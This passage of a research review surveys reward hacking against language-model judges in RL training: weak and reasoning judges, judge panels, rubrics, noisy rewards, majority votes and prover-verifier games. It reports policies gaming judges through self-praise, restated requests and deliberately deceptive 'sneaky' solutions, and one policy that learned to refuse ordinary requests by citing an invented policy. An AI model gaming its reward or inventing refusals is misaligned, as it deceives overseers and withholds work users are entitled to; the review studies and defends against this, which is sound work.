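How long a judge resists may depend only on its own quality, or it may depend on how much better the judge is than the policy. In the second case, even a good judge fails once the policy becomes better than it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem gets worse "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

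Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with a frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the only judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that, soon overtook the judge, and reached 73% on held-out problems, compared with 77% when an answer key supplied the reward. The judge-trained policy's accuracy then declined while its reward kept rising, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. The policy exploited an even weaker judge sooner.

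This is what the lead explanation predicts, but so does the quality explanation, because weakening the judge lowers its quality and its lead together. Wang therefore looked for pairings in which the two would disagree. Wang measured the lead by putting the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy on the same log-odds scale and subtracting one from the other. These are the two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, where the last two columns give the number of steps the policy took to fill 30% and 50% of the available room:

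| Judge and policy | Judge's AUC | Judge's lead | Steps to 30% | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B and the 0.5B policy | 0.844 | 2.40 | 17 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and the 1.5B policy | 0.873 | 1.49 | 45 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and the 0.5B policy | 0.740 | 1.76 | 14 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B and the 1.5B policy | 0.808 | 0.99 | 23 | 37 |

In both comparisons the judge with the smaller lead lasted longer, which contradicts the lead explanation. But the 12 pairings as a whole can't settle whether lead or AUC better explains how long a judge lasts. The lead is the judge's AUC, on the new scale, minus a number that depends only on the policy, so for any single policy, ranking the judges by lead or by AUC gives the same order. Only comparisons between policies can distinguish the two explanations, and Wang had two policies. The estimates are therefore imprecise. The steps to 30% had a rank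 correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the lead, and the interval for the difference runs from 0.00 to 0.91.

Judge quality doesn't fully explain resistance either, because a judge's model family also matters in some way that AUC doesn't measure. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same AUC on the 1.5B policy's solutions (0.702 and 0.697), but the policy reached the 30% mark in 18 steps against Qwen and 34 against Llama.

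Testing the lead explanation requires policies that start below the judge and end well above it. Wang's runs had none, because the policies barely improved. Qwen3-0.6B was the only judge smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the problems, close to the policy's 61%. Gao and colleagues came closer to this design by training policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. Both policies peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, with about the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. This favours the quality explanation, though again with only two policies, neither of which could plan to deceive its reward model. Gao and colleagues expect that their formula may fail for policies that can.

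A stronger judge does resist exploitation for longer, but there is no good evidence yet on whether this advantage ends once the policy becomes more capable than the judge. It is probably safer to assume that it does, since a judge is unlikely to keep spotting mistakes in work it couldn't do itself.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that writes out its reasoning might have caught the faulty sum. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score at once, on open-ended requests that have no answer key. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model to stand in for the truth. This gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9.

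Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the gold judge's scores. Some learned to give only the score. Others also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The researchers used three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters as policies and trained them with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

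| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.88 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, score only, with a rubric for each request | 0.90 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 0.85 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 0.86 | Fell by the end |

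Agreement with the gold judge, measured by a standard coefficient that equals 1 for identical scores, was a poor predictor of how training would go. The 4B reasoning judge agreed less with the gold judge than the 14B score-only judge did, yet it produced policies that the gold judge rated far higher. Larger score-only judges delayed the fall in the gold judge's ratings and allowed a higher peak, as Gao and colleagues had found, but the ratings of every policy trained with a score-only judge had fallen badly by the end. Penalizing drift from the starting policy made no difference.

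Longer reasoning by the judge also helped. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges on the gold judge's low-effort and medium-effort reasoning. These judges wrote 43 and 200 tokens on average, compared with 982 for the original. Policies trained with the low-effort judge fell furthest. Those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, but on average did not match those trained with the original.

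When Liu and colleagues read the outputs behind these results, they found that by step 1,100 the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge was refusing ordinary requests. The gold scores had climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then risen sharply, which had looked like a success. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, the policy replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a remark that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this pattern.

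The gold judge gave these refusals high marks, even though its instructions already contained rules against such tricks, which Liu and colleagues had seen in earlier trials. Several rounds of stricter wording did not help. Other judges also rewarded the refusals. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It preferred the refusing policy's response 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy's response was preferred only 39.1% of the time.

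Liu and colleagues also tried judges that compare two responses, which made training take about six times as long. The Llama policy trained with the reasoning version scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, level with OpenAI's o3. The policy had learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own response happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these additions as the user's real requirements and marked the other response down for missing them.

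The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, so a trick that fooled them was likely to fool the gold judge too. That would explain why policies trained with judges that had not seen this reasoning scored well only with their own judge. It doesn't explain the GPT-4.1 result, since GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. Some weaknesses seem to be common to many language models, and a policy that trains long enough against a fairly strong judge may learn tricks that work on all of them. Wang found a hint of this in maths, where wrong solutions that had fooled the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge hardly fooled Llama-3.2-3B, but those that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges partly fooled it.

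Reasoning is also not always worth the extra compute. Liu and colleagues gave the reasoning judge as much hardware as the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which used a policy with 4 billion parameters, the best policy came from training with a 14B judge that scored without reasoning. Among the judges that reasoned, the 8B one did slightly better than the 14B one. Across 16 combinations of policy and judge, each doubling of a score-only judge's size raised the policy's Elo rating by about 136 points, enough to win roughly 69% of comparisons with a policy trained by the smaller judge. The gain for reasoning judges was 116 points. These ratings describe policies at their best checkpoints, while the declines that Liu and colleagues found came later in training. The ratings also come from a gold judge, so they could be inflated by tricks that work on that judge.

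### Averaging several judges

If judges make different mistakes, a policy that fools one of them should gain little from a panel. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a copy of Gao and colleagues' set-up built from open models. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and combined the scores in three ways. They took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement. Here are three made-up responses, with half the variance as the penalty:

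| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools one model | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Decent | 1.3 from each | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Fools all five | 3 from each | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Averaging the scores ranks the response that fools one model above the decent response. The other two rules correct this, but none of the three helps with the response that fools all five models.

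In one test, Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses and kept the one with the highest combined score. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, to simulate disagreement among human raters, panels improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. The gold score declined when the panel used the mean, but not when it used either of the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the gold score still fell under the cautious rules unless Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced its performance considerably. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later got a similar benefit with less computation by using one reward model with three output heads.

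*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences and was less optimistic. The researchers suspected that reward models built on one pretrained model would share its mistakes, so they pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds. On a summarisation task, they sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest score. That response beat the starting policy's response 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that were pretrained separately.

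In reinforcement learning, the panels mostly held off the decline in quality, and those whose members were pretrained separately did best. The policies still exploited whatever all five members scored highly. In a helpful-assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training moves the policy toward outputs unlike the reward models' training data, and on those outputs the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

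How much a panel adds depends on how often its members err together. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the standard formula. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ as more are added, so even an unlimited number of judges like these would be worth only 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes.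 The correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between families, so a new family adds more than a new prompt, but still not much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

Disagreement within a panel doesn't help find errors that all the judges share. In the simplest model that Afrin and Shihab analyse, a judge's score is the response's true quality, plus an error shared by all the judges, plus an error of its own. Averaging shrinks the judges' own errors but leaves the shared one unchanged. Disagreement reflects only their own errors, so the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues can't correct for a shared one. The panel's scores can't reveal a shared error, because a response that every judge overrates by half a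 point gets the same scores as one that really is half a point better. Only a check from outside the panel, such as an answer key or a person, can distinguish the two.

Afrin and Shihab also tried real reward models on GSM8K, using five models and all 31 panels that can be made from them. For each of 120 test problems, a very weak policy wrote 32 solutions and each panel picked the one it scored highest. At least one solution was right for 44 problems. Averaging the scores of all five models picked a right solution for 12 of these, compared with 9 for the best single model. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average. The panel overestimated the quality of its chosen solutions less than a single model did, but it still failed to pick a right solution for most of the 44 problems.

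A panel quickly reaches its limit when a policy trains against errors that the judges share. Zhou's unanimous panel of three model families accepted 55% of a trained policy's wrong answers, and *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a jury kept a blind spot its members had in common. Panels are a reasonable defence against errors specific to one judge, but they multiply the cost of scoring. A developer may do better to spend the money on one judge with a higher AUC, unless the panel adds a different kind of check, such as a program that runs the code.

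### Rubrics

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, giving the 14B judge a rubric written by the gold judge did not prevent the fall, even though a rubric should leave less room for a judge's taste. A rubric breaks a vague question about quality into specific ones, such as whether a medical answer mentions a warning sign.

Wang and colleagues, who added a bonus for one chosen feature to a rubric judge's score, show how much damage a single bias can do. Their judge was Qwen3.5-27B, nearly seven times the size of the policy. These are the trained policies' scores on a test of instruction following and a test of medical answers, for the runs in which the policy exploited the bonus:

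| Training | Instruction following | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric judge, no bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed layout | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for a warm closing wish | – | 43.2 |

Every exploited bonus reduced the gain from training. In four of the six runs the policy ended up worse than before training, and in the run with closing wishes it was hardly better. A general benchmark judged by another language model could miss this loss entirely. On Arena-Hard, the policy that had learned self-praise on instruction following scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same habits.

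Once a policy had found the bonus, how quickly it adopted the rewarded feature depended on how easily it could produce that feature. When asked directly, the untrained policy produced the favoured words, closing wishes and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the fixed layout only 66% of the time. The layout spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs, and changing the size of the bonus barely affected this.

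Real rubrics have such weaknesses even when nobody plants them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which policies wrote long assessments of their own answers to fool the judge, and the researchers added criteria against it. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), policies also learn to satisfy a rubric's wording while the response as a whole gets worse. It proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins, but this doesn't address the judge's own biases.

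*Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes the rubric during training instead. At each step it ignores a random subset of the criteria, the same subset for every response to a given request, so that GRPO can still compare the responses. A stronger judge that took no part in training rated the policy's responses to unfamiliar medical and science questions higher. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Any one criterion may be ignored, so the policy gains less reward by tailoring responses to it. The method should do little against a habit that the judge rewards under every criterion, such as confident self-praise.

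Another option is to detect when exploitation starts instead. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the training logs, without telling it about the bonus or showing it the rubric judge's scores from before the bonus was added. The agent compared early outputs with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, and searched for the step where the shortcut began to spread. In the six exploited runs, the best version's estimate was off from the reference onset by 20 steps on average and 82 at worst. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately raised no alarm in three of the six runs, perhaps because a warm closing line looks normal in a single answer and is suspicious only when all the others have one too.

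## What does the trained model take over from its judge's mistakes?

Policies exploit a judge by learning to produce outputs that it wrongly accepts, such as a lone "{". Judges also make mistakes that policies don't exploit, such as accepting an occasional wrong answer to a single question, or rejecting right answers, which gives the policy no reward to pursue. Some of these mistakes still affect the trained model, depending mainly on whether they follow a pattern.

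### Random and systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues call a judge's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the topic of the question or the wording of the output. Gupta and Joshi adopt this distinction in their survey.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers at the rate FPR and rejects right ones at the rate FNR (the false-negative rate). The average reward for an answer is then

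FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the first term cancels. The factor in brackets, called J, is the average lead of a right answer over a wrong one. A judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 26.5% of wrong ones has a J of 0.535. Learning should still go in the right direction as long as J is positive. At zero the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

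One experiment in the survey reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. But the formula is only a rough guide. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the formula predicts slow learning at worst for a J of 0.4. False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. In a programming experiment with J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with no errors.

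A policy can learn to avoid a systematic false negative. Egashira and colleagues made their arithmetic checker reject every correct answer written in English. The Qwen policy switched to Chinese, and the OLMo policy inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. If a judge rejects every answer to some kind of question, however, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from those questions.

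That changes if the policy is allowed to decline, because declining then pays better than answering.

### Teaching a model when to decline

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run trained the model with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, then tested it on about 750 new questions. The 814 runs differed mainly in the source of the reward. Sources included an answer key, five open judge models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose errors Yue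 and Vance placed by hand.

Each open judge returned a probability that the answer was correct. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds until each judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the answers.

A judge that accepts few enough answers must reject some right ones, however accurate it is. About 83% of Llama's answers to questions from PopQA, one of the three question sets, were right, so a judge that accepts only 35% of the answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones (1 − 0.35/0.83). To get down to 35%, three of the judges needed thresholds between 0.97 and 0.998, so they rejected many answers that they rated as very probably correct. The Qwen judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the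 Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of only 0.96.

### Verdicts on single answers

When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question. On the training questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept wrong answers from a policy it had trained. On new questions the gap was 3 points, about 9% as large.

The same thing happened with an artificial grader in place of a judge. The grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of all wrong answers, chosen by a scrambling function of the question and answer, so there was no pattern to learn. After the policies were trained, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. Most of the memorising appeared when a question came up a second time or later.

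Yue and Vance put several kinds of error on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

| Error in the reward | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary wrong answers accepted | 0.01 |
| Wrong answers that one judge accepts | 0.09 |
| Right answers that a strict judge rejects | 0.17–0.27 |
| Long wrong answers accepted | 0.67 |
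| Right answers rejected for chosen types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The last two rows involve features that the policy can recognise in any question or answer. In all eight runs with a reward for long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions.

The judge's correct verdicts on single answers carry over to new questions no better than its wrong ones. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple baseline, in which the untrained model sampled 32 answers to each question and declined the questions where its samples agreed least, as often as the trained policy declined. On a scale where a right answer counts 100 and "I don't know" counts 50, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, a difference within the noise. They estimate that a grader's knowledge corrects about one answer in a hundred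 on new questions. This makes sense, since a reward can only favour answers the policy already produces, and the policy answers new questions without the grader.

The drift penalty partly explains this result. In runs without it, 22% to 94% of answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge.

### Twelve answers about vanished countries

The training questions from PopQA included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the Qwen judge at its strictest setting rejected 11 of those answers.

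Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of them seen in training. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 of the others. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 and 1% of the 65. For the Roman Empire, it had answered "Rome" in all 32 samples before training, and afterwards it declined to answer. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the correct capital for 94% of the states it had refused, so it had retained most of these facts.

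GRPO's arithmetic may explain why so few examples were enough. Suppose seven of eight samples say "Rome" and one says "I don't know". If the judge rejects "Rome", the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 and each "Rome" gets −0.38. If the judge accepts "Rome", the signs reverse. "Rome" is useful for very few questions, whereas "I don't know" fits any question, so the policy can learn from these updates which sorts of question to refuse. Yue and Vance found that one pass through the data was enough for this, but not for memorising wrong answers.

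To check that the twelve verdicts were the cause, they removed the judge. An artificial grader copied the rejections of a real judge onto the training questions, and they changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers. They did this with the strict Mistral judge's rejections, and for Llama also with those of the Qwen judge at a looser setting, where it accepts as many answers as the answer key does. The table gives the share of known former-state capitals that the trained policies refused:

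| Of the 12 right answers, rejected | Llama, looser grader | Llama, strict grader | Qwen policy, strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | – | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | – | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 90% | 97% | 76% |

The result is clearest under the looser setting. The policies refused 0%, 1% and 13% of the capitals in the three runs where the grader accepted all twelve, and 79%, 93% and 100% in the three where it rejected all twelve. Under the strict grader, the policies refused some capitals even when it accepted all twelve, because it rejected so many other right answers that the policies declined most questions.

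The policies also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. Of the capitals that Llama had known, the strict OLMo judge would have rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones, while the policy trained with it refused 89% and 5%.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the judges' mistakes. When Yue and Vance had the Qwen judge answer another set of questions itself, it correctly answered 67% to 81% of those on which it had rejected a right answer. Having the judge answer first, which Zhou tested as a remedy for false positives, might therefore have prevented many of these rejections too, though Yue and Vance did not try it.

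The same loss appeared with questions of the form "In what country is X?". Policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this form that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples. Policies trained with equally strict random rejection refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. Both lost categories consist of simple factual questions. Yue and Vance looked for something similar in judges of open-ended requests, but those judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so it is unknown whether longer tasks have the same problem.

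### Why the usual measures missed it

A developer would normally monitor accuracy and the share of questions the model declines, but neither would reveal the problem here. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for policies that were trained with random rejections and declined equally often. The strict judges changed which questions the policies refused without changing the total.

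In the experiment with the looser grader, the runs that lost the former-state capitals declined to answer 6% of the ordinary test questions, and the runs that kept them declined 8%. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions were about former-state capitals that Llama knew, so refusing all 11 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The problem also occurs at less extreme settings. When two of the real judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama earned nearly as much as with the usual threshold and gave a third as many wrong answers, so a developer might well choose that setting. But with these judges, Llama refused an average of 42% and 38% of the questions about former-state capitals, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 68%. With the other two judges tested at this setting, it refused only 3% and 7%.

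Yue and Vance also trained policies on the majority verdict of all five judges, set to accept 35% of answers. The panel was better than its members at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve. After training, the Qwen policy refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy 95%. As in other panels, the judges shared most of their errors. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A looser panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train with one.

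Counting the judge's rejections by question type before training does help. The count needs no answer key, since it can use the answers on which nearly all of the untrained model's samples agree. It predicted fairly well which types Llama would lose under strict judges, but not under looser ones, which rejected too few answers to rank the types.

### Replacing the judge with the model's own vote

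If policies mostly learn to use their own confidence, the reward may not need a judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 answers matched, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" received a reward. Yue and Vance took this vote once, before training, and kept the key fixed.

Policies trained this way scored 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key, averaged over the two models and three question sets, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. They refused to name 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known, compared with 82% and 98% under the strict Qwen judge.

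In one of the six combinations, the Qwen policy on TriviaQA, the vote fell 3.4 points short. The model is overconfident there, and its most common answer was right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. In the other combinations, 8 to 23 were enough. Raising the threshold from 20 to 27 fixed the problem, but choosing the threshold requires questions with known answers, so the method still needs some labels.

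Matching the answer key is also a modest result, because these policies learned little from the key beyond when to decline. A vote among samples already contains most of that information. Sonnet as judge did 2.0 points better than the vote, and the Qwen judge did 3.1 points better when it could see the reference answer.

### A vote that moves with the policy

Other methods repeat the vote at every training step, using the current policy's outputs. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, sampled 16 outputs per question, took the most common answer as correct, and gave every matching output a reward of 1. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to every question. In one output, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as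 the final answer. Because the outputs all agreed, they all earned the full reward.

Not every model collapsed. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical pretraining stayed stable on maths. Llama models failed on maths, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama improved under the same reward after training on more mathematical text and on worked reasoning.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared a moving vote with a fixed one by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems. With the moving vote, accuracy on other tests at first rose as fast as with the answer key. After 400 to 600 steps, accuracy began to fall just as the reward jumped, and the policy ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. When they instead took the votes once from the starting model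 and stored them, training stayed stable and accuracy reached about the same level as the moving vote's peak.

Early in training, the rewards from a moving majority vote are correct more often than the majority answers themselves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and so correctly get no reward.

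The collapse comes from answers that can be given to any question. Suppose a hard problem gets 16 scattered answers, of which three are 0 and no other answer appears more than twice. The majority answer is then 0, and GRPO gives those three outputs an advantage of +2.08. The update makes 0 a little more likely on every problem, so 0 wins the vote more easily on the next hard problem, and the effect compounds. Once every output is 0, the reward is at its maximum. With stored votes, the first hard problem may also have 0 as its label, but the labels of the other problems are already set, so answering 0 to them gets no reward. This is consistent with another result from Shafayat and colleagues, who found that training on only the easiest third of the problems, where the samples agree more, significantly delayed the collapse.

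A moving vote can also be harmless when there are few questions. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the policy settled on one answer to each problem, after which every group was unanimous and the updates stopped. No new problems kept arriving to push it towards giving the same answer to every problem.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives a similar explanation of when a vote can replace a check. It depends on whether the errors across a batch of questions share a component. Wrong labels that differ from question to question have little in common, while labeling every question 0 repeats the same error.

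Stored votes have the opposite weakness of never improving. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tracked the accuracy of such labels while training Qwen3-4B. Accuracy rose briefly under the moving vote, then fell to zero. It stayed around 25% with a frozen reference model and kept rising with one that slowly followed the policy. Similarly, the judge in AudioRSI did best when it was updated neither too often nor too rarely.

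Some models can still improve when many of their training labels are wrong. Rahman and colleagues replaced part of an answer key with the untrained model's most common wrong answers, which are the answers a stored vote gives when it is wrong. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once 50% were wrong.

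Stored votes and frozen judges both stay fixed during training, but a stored vote rewards only one answer per question, so the policy can't find a new kind of output that earns more, whereas a frozen judge will score any text the policy produces. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy rewarded for a model's confidence in its output. It exploited a frozen copy of the model after about 100 steps, while the version that updated with the policy lasted 150. Storing a judge's verdicts as a fixed key would prevent this kind of exploit but preserve the judge's mistakes. When Yue and Vance stored a strict judge's verdicts before training, the Qwen policy refused to name 82% of the former-state capitals it had known, exactly as it had with the judge running live.

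## Can training against deliberate deception tie persuasiveness to truth?

Instead of freezing the judge, which fixes its blind spots, developers can train it on text written to fool it. A limited version of this adds near-empty replies to the judge's training data as negative examples, but someone has to know beforehand that such replies can fool the judge. In a prover–verifier game, a model searches for these tricks instead.

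Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games in 2021 and tried them in toy settings. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the version for language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). The prover is the policy and the verifier is the judge, but the verifier does not stay frozen.

### Helpful and sneaky

The prover is one model whose prompt assigns it one of two roles. In both roles it has to convince the verifier, but the helpful role requires a correct solution and the sneaky role an incorrect one. A sneaky prover should learn to write solutions like the one to the cyclist problem that averages the two speeds and gets 12.5 km/h.

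Kirchner and colleagues call the prover's solutions checkable if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Soundness requires a low false-positive rate on the wrong answers a policy could learn to write, as well as on those it writes now.

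In the game, an output that fits its role always earns more reward than one that doesn't, even if the second is more convincing. Among outputs that fit, the more convincing one earns more. For the helpful role, this gives the same ordering as the listener reward, where no well-formatted wrong answer can outscore a right one. Fit is determined with an answer key, so the verifier's score is never used as a substitute for correctness.

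In theory, this leads to soundness. Suppose the verifier settles on a way of scoring and the provers then respond as well as they can. If the verifier gives any credit to some wrong solution, the sneaky prover will switch to that solution, and the verifier will make an error it could have avoided. So a verifier that can't improve any further gives no credit to any wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness. The proof assumes provers that can write anything and always find their best response, which real models can't do, so the experiments aim only for approximate completeness and soundness.

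The reward that worked best in practice bends the first rule. The training code centres the verifier's scores within a group of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores above average earns its centred score if it fits the role and loses that amount if it doesn't. Everything below average gets −1. Here are four made-up solutions, with the reward each would get in either role:

| Solution | Centred score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
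|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.3 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a wrong but fairly convincing solution earns more reward than a right but unconvincing one, which violates the theory's rule. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows the rule, with a constant penalty for every solution whose correctness doesn't match its role, but it trained worse verifiers. They attribute this to the two roles quickly developing different styles, which lets a verifier tell right from wrong by style without learning any mathematics. A small classifier could distinguish the roles throughout training with the stricter reward, but with the looser one it did no better than chance by the last round.

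### Rounds of attack and repair

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and the problems of GSM8K, plus about 100,000 synthetic ones. They kept half of the problems for the verifier and half for the prover. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a verifier from its starting weights to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
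2. Train a prover from its starting weights, in both roles, against that verifier.

Only the collection of solutions carries over to the next round. The verifier is a frozen judge during the second step, and the sneaky prover deliberately tries to get high scores for wrong solutions, as exploiting policies do by accident. The wrong solutions that succeed become training examples for the next verifier.

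With each round, the sneaky prover needed more steps to find wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. This could have been because the two roles shared weights, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers that only played the sneaky role, using three different rewards. These also generally needed more steps against later verifiers. Robustness also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute resisted every attack after the first round for the full 8,000 steps, while one with a thousandth remained exploitable for several rounds.

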